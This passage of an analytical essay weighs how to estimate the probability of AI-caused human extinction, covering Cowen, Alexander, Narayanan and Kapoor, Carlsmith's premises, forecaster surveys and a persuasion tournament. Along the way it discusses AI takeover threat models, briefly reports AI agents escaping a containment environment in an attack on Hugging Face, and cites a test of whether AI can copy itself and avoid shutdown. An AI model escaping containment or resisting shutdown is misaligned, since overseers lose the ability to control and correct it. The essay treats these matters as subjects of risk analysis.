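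Neither count justifies a figure quite that extreme. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a rate from a few cases, turns k events in n cases into a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. Someone who thinks both comparisons equally apt would put the risk at 47%, while someone who thinks the inventions nine times as apt would put it at 10%. The answer depends almost entirely on how apt each comparison is, which can't be settled by counting cases.

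Both sets of cases have other problems. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the tally would be zero even if humanity had merely been lucky. *Homo habilis* didn't design its successor, and a population that slowly evolves into a new species hasn't been wiped out in the usual sense. It is better to choose between the two sets by asking why the past cases turned out as they did. Inventions have stayed under human control partly because they couldn't make plans of their own, and the dispute is about whether that will also be true of superintelligence.

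Another reading is that death is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders who need uranium, or creatures who like extreme heat and want to settle on Venus. If Alexander lists 99 harmless possibilities and one fatal one, he can call the danger 1%, and he can lower that figure by thinking of more harmless ones. But a pessimist could split the fatal outcome into 99 different ways of dying, which would raise the danger to 50% even though nobody had learned anything about aliens. Both estimates rely on the principle of indifference, which Belrose and Pope accused the pessimists of misusing.

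Cowen is right that specific scenarios are unlikely, but many different scenarios could end in extinction, so extinction isn't necessarily unlikely. In the same way, a person is certain to die even though any particular cause of death is fairly unlikely.

The remaining possibility is that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. Without proof either way, people still have to make their best guess, and Alexander says that guess should be 50% for a statement they know nothing about.

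Alexander's label is slightly unfair to Cowen, whose case for going ahead rests on the claim that standing still is impossible as well as on the claim that nobody knows what will happen. But Cowen also calls extinction a distant possibility and says the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and neither statement follows from radical agnosticism. He never gives a probability for extinction, and Alexander complains that "distant" could mean 1% or 33%.

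### Replies and later versions

Mowshowitz, who also answered Cowen in 2023, agrees with him about nearly every other technology, and even about the AI systems of that time, but disputes the history. Someone watching the first people use fire could have predicted that humans would harness more and more of nature, spread across the Earth, and destroy much of what other animals valued. That forecast has no details, like Yudkowsky and Soares's easy calls, and it would have been correct. Fire was good for the species that controlled it, but it may not have been good for the other animals.

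Mowshowitz wouldn't board Cowen's plane even with 90% confidence that it would land safely. If everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on building a safer plane first. He accepts that competition with China might leave no good options. Suppose, using numbers he doesn't endorse, that building AI quickly in America carried a 50% chance of death and letting China build it carried a 75% chance. Going ahead might then be the lesser evil, but he thinks people should do so with heavy hearts and without pretending that the 50% is "undefined and therefore almost zero".

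In later statements, Cowen put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI risk. In an interview that he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that they needed to make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. Book Haven, a Stanford blog, quotes him in *Tyler Cowen* as never having been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world. "You haven't convinced me" is a more reasonable position than "nobody can know", because it accepts that some argument could be convincing. But it justifies a low estimate of the risk only for someone who had a reason to start with one, which again raises the question of which reference class to start from.

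He still makes long-range predictions himself. According to the subtitle of his essay with Avital Balwit, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (2025), AI can bring unprecedented flourishing and will cause a crisis over what it is to be a person.

### What survives of Cowen's case

His warning about long arguments is at least partly right. He mocks nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being sound. That is a serious problem for a pessimist whose confidence rests on that argument alone. But few people would call a 39% chance distant, and the conclusion could be true for some other reason even if the argument fails.

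Optimists also multiply chains of probabilities. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose views come up below, listed five things that all had to happen before AI took over and suggested a probability for each: people build AGI (95%), they turn it into powerful agents before alignment becomes easy (65%), alignment fails (20%), the misaligned systems are able to take over (50%), and no well-behaved AI stops them (15%). These multiply to about 1%. Raising the last three to 40%, 70% and 40% gives about 7%, and it would be hard to show that those guesses are worse. Listing everything an outcome requires tends to make that outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster or survival.

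Cowen also points out that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of success, so people may give them too much weight. But a real danger would be easy to describe too, so the ease of telling the story isn't evidence either way.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gives some further support to Cowen's suspicion. He notes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, and that it can be reasonable to give a newly suggested threat something like a 10% chance of being real. If 10% is a fair estimate for each of ten such threats, careful study would, on average, dismiss nine and confirm one. A threat that is too hard to study stays at 10%, and so ends up near the top of the list of worries. Its high rank may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to analyse. But the 10% estimate is still not too high, since on average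 one of the ten threats is real.

A weaker version of Cowen's claim about policy is right. Stopping AI also has effects that nobody can foresee, so uncertainty about AI isn't, by itself, a reason to stop or to go ahead. To justify "take the plunge", Cowen also needs to predict that the calm period will end soon, that AI will extend American leadership, and that no international agreement is possible. These are medium-term forecasts about geopolitics, which he has just said nobody is good at making for radical technologies.

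### Are the probabilities any use to governments?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a more careful case against relying on forecasts. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on estimates of extinction risk that nobody can justify, but they don't mind researchers or companies making such estimates.

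A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have some of both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the energy of an impact to how often large ones happen. AI has no comparable cases or physics, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates indistinguishable from zero on the graph.

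Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records, the usual way to choose between forecasters, fail for very small probabilities. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only 1% of events. Under logarithmic scoring, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, their scores on those events differ by something like 0.01 on average, or about 0.0001 over all events. Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3, and averaging over N forecasts divides that by the square root of N. After 10,000 forecasts, luck still accounts for about 0.003, thirty times the difference in skill. Telling the two apart would take on the order of a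 hundred million forecasts, or around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring does penalize forecasters who underestimate rare events, very severely if they said zero and the event happened. They infer that forecasters have an incentive to overestimate these risks. This is plausible for rare events that people survive, but less plausible for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

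Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk can't be estimated, but they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. A reader of their essay asked whether the uncertainty doesn't apply to that claim too. If nobody can say how large the risk is, how do they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it?

They have a partial answer, because one can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly whether crashes are common or rare. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would spread any flaw in one model to everything built on it, and would let only those companies' researchers study the models closely. But they also admit that limiting access looks appealing, and possibly necessary, if one expects superintelligence.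 Whether limiting access helps or harms therefore depends on which future is coming, so their argument against it relies on a forecast.

They also say that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimates behind the restriction. This is a respectable principle of liberal government about who must defend a policy, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is, so someone could accept it completely and still put the probability of extinction at 20%.

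Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice is to prefer policies that help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. This is sensible and needs very little forecasting. But they also cautiously recommend policies like encouraging open releases of AI models, which would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose such a policy gains 1 point in a normal future and loses 50 in a future with superintelligence. It is worth adopting only if the chance of the second future is below 1/51, or about 2%. Governments deciding whether to adopt it would need some view of that probability, even if they never wrote it down. Molly Hickman (2024) defended forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus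 but was not writing on its behalf. She thinks such probabilities can be useful for policy.

Another reader pointed out that a probability of AI catastrophe, whoever quotes it, is not very informative unless the forecaster also says what people are going to do. Asteroid risk can be measured against what would happen if people did nothing, but AI has no such baseline because it exists only if people build it. Companies also try to make AI controllable simply to have a product worth selling.

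### Ignorance and mechanism

Some optimism about AI rests on the claim that nobody can foresee disaster, and some on a mechanism that is supposed to make things go well. Unpredictability defeats the first kind, because not knowing the outcome is no reason to expect any particular one. It only lowers confidence in the second. Similarly, an airline passenger has no reason for confidence just because nobody can say how the flight will end, but has good reason if engineers have tested the wing under loads far greater than any storm could produce. That reason would be weaker if the plane had a new kind of wing.

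Belrose and Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" is an early argument for optimism based on a specific mechanism. They reason that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model and choose everything it trains on, which gives them far more power over it than any parent or government has over a person. According to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, whose author is much more pessimistic, they put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

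*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. It grants that having the weights is a reason for hope, and that researchers can probably work out eventually what is going on inside the model. But this research has been slow and may not be ready when it is needed. This is the right way to challenge a proposed mechanism, because it examines whether the mechanism works and for how long.

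How much confidence should be lost? Let m be the probability that the mechanism still works on a superintelligence. Suppose catastrophe has a 1% chance if it works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

risk = m × 1% + (1 − m) × 50%

The risk is 5.9% if m is 90%, and 20.6% if m is 60%. To keep the risk below 2%, the optimist has to be about 98% sure that a method tested on current systems will work on far more capable ones. Modest confidence in a mechanism can therefore support a fairly hopeful view, but confident optimism requires near-certainty about the mechanism.

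Newer evidence bears on m. Amodei's account of personas and Chen and colleagues' automated repairs both suggest that training can shape a model's behaviour, and both come from systems that people could still test and correct. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on a different mechanism, the slow spread of inventions through an economy. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar obstacles to slow AI. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades, and says of society's readiness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

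That remark is rather confident for someone who thinks nobody can estimate those risks, but it comes with reasons that others can dispute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough without also giving them the right aims. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against relying on control, since the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, though OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

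*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies. They are fairly open about assuming that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for familiar patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They use past inventions as a reference class for the speed of change but reject them as one for the probability of extinction. This is consistent, because there are many records of how fast inventions spread and none of superintelligence. But their optimism about catastrophe depends on AI resembling past technologies in how well people can control it, as well as in how fast it spreads.

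### The tension in Goertzel's optimism

In his 2015 review, Goertzel says nobody can know much about what the first AGI systems will be like, so nobody can say anything "especially confident" about their risks. Later, he judges that the odds of advanced AGI killing everyone are "not that high" and that the odds of it saving us from terrorists with other advanced technologies are "pretty high".

The first pair of statements is consistent, because a person can make a tentative estimate and admit that it deserves little confidence. Goertzel calls his estimate subjective and the whole debate tricky. "Not that high" is also vague enough to cover 5% or 25%. He would contradict himself only if he meant a figure near zero and was confident in it.

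It is less clear whether Goertzel has justified even a tentative estimate. He complains that Bostrom gives no particularly strong arguments for his own probabilities. He also argues that uncertainty about frightening outcomes doesn't justify giving them a high probability, which is true, but it doesn't justify a low one either. His reason for optimism is that people will raise and teach the minds they build. This can support some optimism because it describes how a good outcome could come about. But he also accepts that an AGI free to modify itself will probably drift away from the human-friendly goals it began with, so a good upbringing is evidence mainly about its early years.

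Goertzel's case against slowing down depends on his more optimistic claim, that AGI would protect humanity from terrorists. AGI would have to be both able and willing to do so, and he has said that we know little about what these systems will be like. Suppose that without AGI, other technologies have a 5% chance of wiping people out, and that AGI would remove four-fifths of that danger if it didn't kill everyone itself. Building it then lowers the total risk only if its own chance of killing everyone is below about 4%. At 10%, which might still be described as "not that high", building it would raise the total from 5% to nearly 11%.

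Goertzel also argues, much as Cowen does, that humanity has never known what it was doing and has always pressed on into unknown territory. He adds that stopping all dangerous technologies would take a global police state, which probably wouldn't work anyway. This is a serious point about feasibility, but it would be just as true if the odds of extinction were 90%. Humanity's record of pressing on and surviving is also weak evidence of safety, because only a species that had survived could look back on such a record.

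### The same test for pessimists

In Goertzel's summary, Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe that the future course of a self-improving superintelligence will usually be very hard to predict, and that the human race will quite likely end. Goertzel accepts the first claim and mostly rejects the second. Since both sides can start from the same unpredictability and reach opposite conclusions, each conclusion must also depend on some other premise.

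Ignorance of how an AI works can't by itself justify near-certainty that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares add the claim that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome, but other pessimists sometimes give no such further reason. In the discussion of *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a campaigner for a moratorium on AI writes that developers don't know what the numbers in their models represent. The campaigner therefore expects them to build a superintelligence they don't understand, and gives about an 80% chance that everyone dies shortly afterwards. Most of the other 20% comes from governments delaying superintelligence until researchers have solved the problems, so the campaigner thinks that without a delay, everyone's death is close to certain.

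Mowshowitz comes close to making the safe uncertainty fallacy in reverse. He says that if we were truly agnostic, we should notice that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain little that we value. But counting possible arrangements is no better a guide to what will happen than counting starship scenarios was in Cowen's case. Most possible arrangements of the atoms in a kitchen aren't a kitchen, yet we expect the kitchen to still be there tomorrow.

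He also has a better argument, which does describe a mechanism. He says the world suits people because they have been the strongest intelligence arranging it, and that something more capable with other aims would rearrange it to suit those aims. This could be right even if nobody can predict any of the steps. But it assumes that the AI's aims would leave no room for people, and unpredictability lowers confidence in that assumption just as it does in Belrose and Pope's mechanism. A pessimist might be 90% sure of a theory on which catastrophe is 99% likely, and think catastrophe 10% likely if the theory is wrong. Their overall probability of catastrophe should then be about 90%. Reaching 98% would take about 99% confidence in a theory that nobody has yet been able to test on a superintelligence.

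## How much confidence the uncertainty allows

If unpredictability alone supports neither catastrophe nor safety, people still need a way to decide how likely catastrophe is. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander's rule is to start at 50% for a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Anyone who prefers another figure has to give a specific argument for it, because uncertainty alone doesn't justify it.

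This works for bloxors, because nobody has a reason to favour the statement over its denial. It fails when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose advanced AI will do exactly one of three things: kill everyone, permanently take control of the future, or leave people in charge. Someone who knew nothing else would have to give each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. Giving each a third would fix the sum, but catastrophe would then have a probability of two thirds, since the first two outcomes are both catastrophes. The same person, knowing no more, would get one half by listing only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and one in a hundred by listing a hundred outcomes of which one was a catastrophe.

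The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose all you know is that an AI company's computing power will take between one and four months to double. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it doubles in under two months is one third. But you could describe the same range as a growth rate of 0.25 to 1 doublings a month. If every growth rate in that range is equally likely, the chance becomes two thirds.

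Alexander recognizes the problem in other people's arguments, and rejects counting starship scenarios because they aren't equally specific or equally likely. But "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" aren't equally specific either. In practice he doesn't apply his rule to AI, and says his 33% estimate comes from having thought about the question a lot.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives a startling claim a modest-looking probability such as 1%, offers no substantial new evidence, and then argues that even a 1% chance of an enormous loss is serious. *Epistemics* holds that strong and implausible claims need extensive argument before they deserve even 1%. This is a fair objection to any figure based on ignorance alone. But calling a claim implausible in advance already gives it a low probability, and whether AI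 catastrophe deserves one depends on which past cases it resembles.

### A range in place of a number

A person who thinks no single number is justified can give a range. In *imprecise probability*, a belief is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 2% to 40%, and the person updates every member of the set when new evidence arrives. A range can show how little evidence someone has, which a single number can't. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times might give heads a probability of 50%, and someone who has never heard of bloxors might give the same probability to a claim about them, but the second person could say "anywhere from 5% to 95%" instead.

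The main problem with using a range of probabilities arises when the person has to act. If a safety measure costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe that does 100 units of damage, it is worth buying only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. For someone whose range runs from 2% to 40%, the measure is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not others, so the theory doesn't settle whether to buy it. They could add a rule, such as always using the worst number in the range, but then they'd act like someone who believed the probability was 40%. The problem doesn't arise for a measure that costs 1 unit, because it is worth buying at every probability from 2% to 40%.

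Very wide ranges are also slow to narrow. If someone puts the probability that the danger is real between 1% and 99%, and then sees something ten times as likely if it is real than if it isn't, the new range is about 9% to 99.9%, so even this strong evidence leaves them unable to say much about the risk.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either. The paper argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people have to work with them anyway whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for objective figures, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Alexander's 33% and somebody else's 1%.

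### Allowing for a faulty argument

Most people in this dispute know enough to have an argument, but that argument might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how to account for this. It imagines a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster *provided the report's reasoning is sound*, and the reasoning could contain a mistake.

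Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false. The probability of the first is P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A, and the probability of the second is P(X|not A)P(not A). The two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The term P(X|not A) is the probability you'd give to catastrophe if you learned that the argument was unsound. It usually isn't zero, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

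Suppose a pessimist has an argument that makes catastrophe 95% likely, and an optimist has one that makes it 1% likely. Each thinks their own argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 10% if it isn't. The pessimist's overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4, or 61%, and the optimist's is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4, or 4.6%.

The pessimist's figure has fallen by 34 percentage points, while the optimist's has risen by only 3.6. The optimist's has changed more in proportion, since it is now 4.6 times what it was and the pessimist's has fallen by only about a third. Both figures include the same 4 percentage points for the case where the argument fails. This is a small addition to the pessimist's 57%, but it is most of the optimist's total, because the case where the optimist's argument is sound contributes only 0.6%.

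Doubt about the argument can raise a very low estimate many times over. If the one-in-a-billion report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues add that the same doubt lowers extremely high estimates. The pessimist, for example, began by giving humanity a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe and ended at 39%, nearly eight times as much.

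Confidence in an argument like this should allow for the chance that the argument itself is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is higher. Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Studies of hospitals suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though lives depend on the dose being right.

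The weakest part of an argument about AI is usually its theory or how that theory is applied, not its arithmetic. Someone might be 75% sure of a general theory of how training produces aims and, if that theory is right, 80% sure that it applies to the systems people will build. Their confidence that the theory is both right and applicable is then 60%, before allowing for errors in arithmetic. A second argument can help, since two independent arguments that are each 60% likely to be sound have a 16% chance of both failing. But many of the arguments for catastrophe share a premise about what training does to an AI's aims, and would fail together if it were false.

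The fallback matters as much as the trust. With 60% trust throughout, the results are:

| Fallback | Pessimist (argument gives 95%) | Optimist (argument gives 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 77.0% | 20.6% |

The optimist's answer varies by a factor of about 20, although their argument stays the same. The 20.6% matches the earlier figure for an optimist who was 60% sure of a mechanism for keeping AI safe, and for the same reason.

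Ord and colleagues warn that the probability to fall back on if an argument is flawed is generally even harder to estimate than the chance that it is flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests going back to whatever you believed before you heard the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a chance of 999,999,999 in a billion and turns out to be broken, you return to something like 50%. But Bob's one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players needs no upward correction, because you would have believed it without a model. People disagree about which case AI resembles. Someone who starts from the view that new technologies don't kill everyone will think a tiny probability of catastrophe needs no correction, as in the lottery, while someone who starts from what happened to less intelligent species will see it as the output of a doubtful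 argument.

### Multiplying the premises

Another way to get a number is to break the argument into premises, estimate each one, and multiply. Joe Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which asked about catastrophe by 2070. Slightly simplified, his premises and original probabilities were:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
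2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
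6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Their product is about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year. The original 5% is lowered by the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Assuming the first two premises gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, which better addresses what happens *if* people build advanced AI.

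Small differences in the probability given to each premise make a large difference to the product. Six premises at 80% each give a risk of 26%, while six at 90% give 53%, about twice as much. Few people could explain why they had put a premise about the future of AI at 80% rather than 90%.

Yudkowsky thinks the method is biased as well as sensitive. He calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy*: you can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate-sounding probability. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. At about 50% each, they gave him roughly a 2% chance. Trump won. (One such case proves little by itself, since events with a 2% chance do happen one time in 50.)

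Yudkowsky identifies several mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome stage by stage. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability of 98%, even when it deserves it. They forget that the outcome could come about by a route that skips a stage. And when they estimate a later stage, they don't fully account for the earlier stages having happened, even though that may show they had misunderstood the situation.

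This last error can be large. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it's hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 40% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately would give each one the average chance, 67.5%, and estimate the chance of catastrophe as 0.675^6, or about 9%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95^6 and 0.40^6, which is about 37%. Once the first few steps have happened, alignment is probably hard, and the remaining steps are much more likely than they looked at the start.

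Defenders of multiplying probabilities reasonably reply that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a person who refuses to list them has to rely on an overall impression, which could also be biased. The errors are also avoidable. Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally and gave one of them 95%, so a critic has to show which premise he got wrong. Naming a fallacy doesn't show that, or that the right answer is close to 100%.

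Treating the multiplied estimate as one more argument that could be faulty can give both sides some weight. Someone who half trusts Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, and would otherwise say 40%, ends up at 22.5%.

The premises of an argument are easy to confuse with stages of development, especially since Yudkowsky calls the fallacy the "multiple-stage fallacy". None of Carlsmith's six premises is a training stage or a system generation. Each premise the argument needs lowers the product of the probabilities, whereas each new generation of systems can raise the risk by creating another chance for something to go wrong. If developers build ten generations, and each has an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe provided the earlier ones didn't, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. So it is reasonable to doubt an argument for disaster because it is long and complicated,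 but not to think disaster unlikely because the path to superintelligence is long and complicated.

### What people estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, which collected responses for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

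*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The median later doubled, while the mean rose only slightly. Because people favor round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten. It's hard to know which way the missing replies bias the results. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an earlier invitation because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey exaggerates concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario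 Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast for a survey to collect.

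Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2026 paper on public views, people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to spend their time on the subject. The same caution applies to estimates from individual insiders. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI companies, says that Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at no less than 10%. The interviewers admit that their sample isn't representative.

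Hubinger said in September 2026 that he sees a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His earlier estimates for three separate dangers came to roughly 29–39% when combined. The two figures are compatible because the newer one covers only a decade and excludes catastrophes that people survive.

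The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different outcome, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid enough that AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Such a disaster could leave seven billion people alive and in charge, so it needn't be a catastrophe as defined here. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be a catastrophe under this definition but wouldn't count in the survey. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

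Estimates are much higher when the definition of catastrophe is broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030 if people carry on as usual. A headline could accurately report the figures from any of these surveys as "the chance of AI catastrophe".

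### Two groups that stayed apart

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters argued for months without agreeing. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly specialists recommended by funders and others in the effective altruism movement. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

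The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the groups could describe each other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Another now thought AI was more likely to take over than to cause an existential catastrophe as the study defined it, so their forecast fell even though they were no less worried about humans losing control.

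Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

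Even one of the best of 250 questions gives a small result because a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. For example, suppose a sceptic is at 1% and a question has a 20% chance of a yes. If a yes would raise them to 3.4%, a no has to lower them to about 0.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues treat a question like that as fairly informative, yet either answer leaves the sceptic far below 20%.

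The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' top cruxes were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to such a demonstration, although it didn't establish that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

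The sceptics and the concerned group did agree on a good deal. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that a wider set of terrible outcomes, including mass death and very low well-being, would occur within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

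The sceptics' 0.12% looks bold under the faulty-argument formula. With a fallback of 10%, they would have to be at least 98.8% sure of the argument behind it. They could reply that they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and moved up a little, without relying on an argument that might be faulty. In that case 0.12% needs no correction, just as with Bob's lottery ticket. The concerned group started instead from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. After eight weeks of discussion, neither group had adopted the other's starting point. Several sceptics called their own low figures worryingly high, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

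### Disagreements that aren't technical

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are mostly philosophical, and concern how technology changes societies more than how AI works. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. In their account, the two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't settle any of these questions. Fisher and Severini also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

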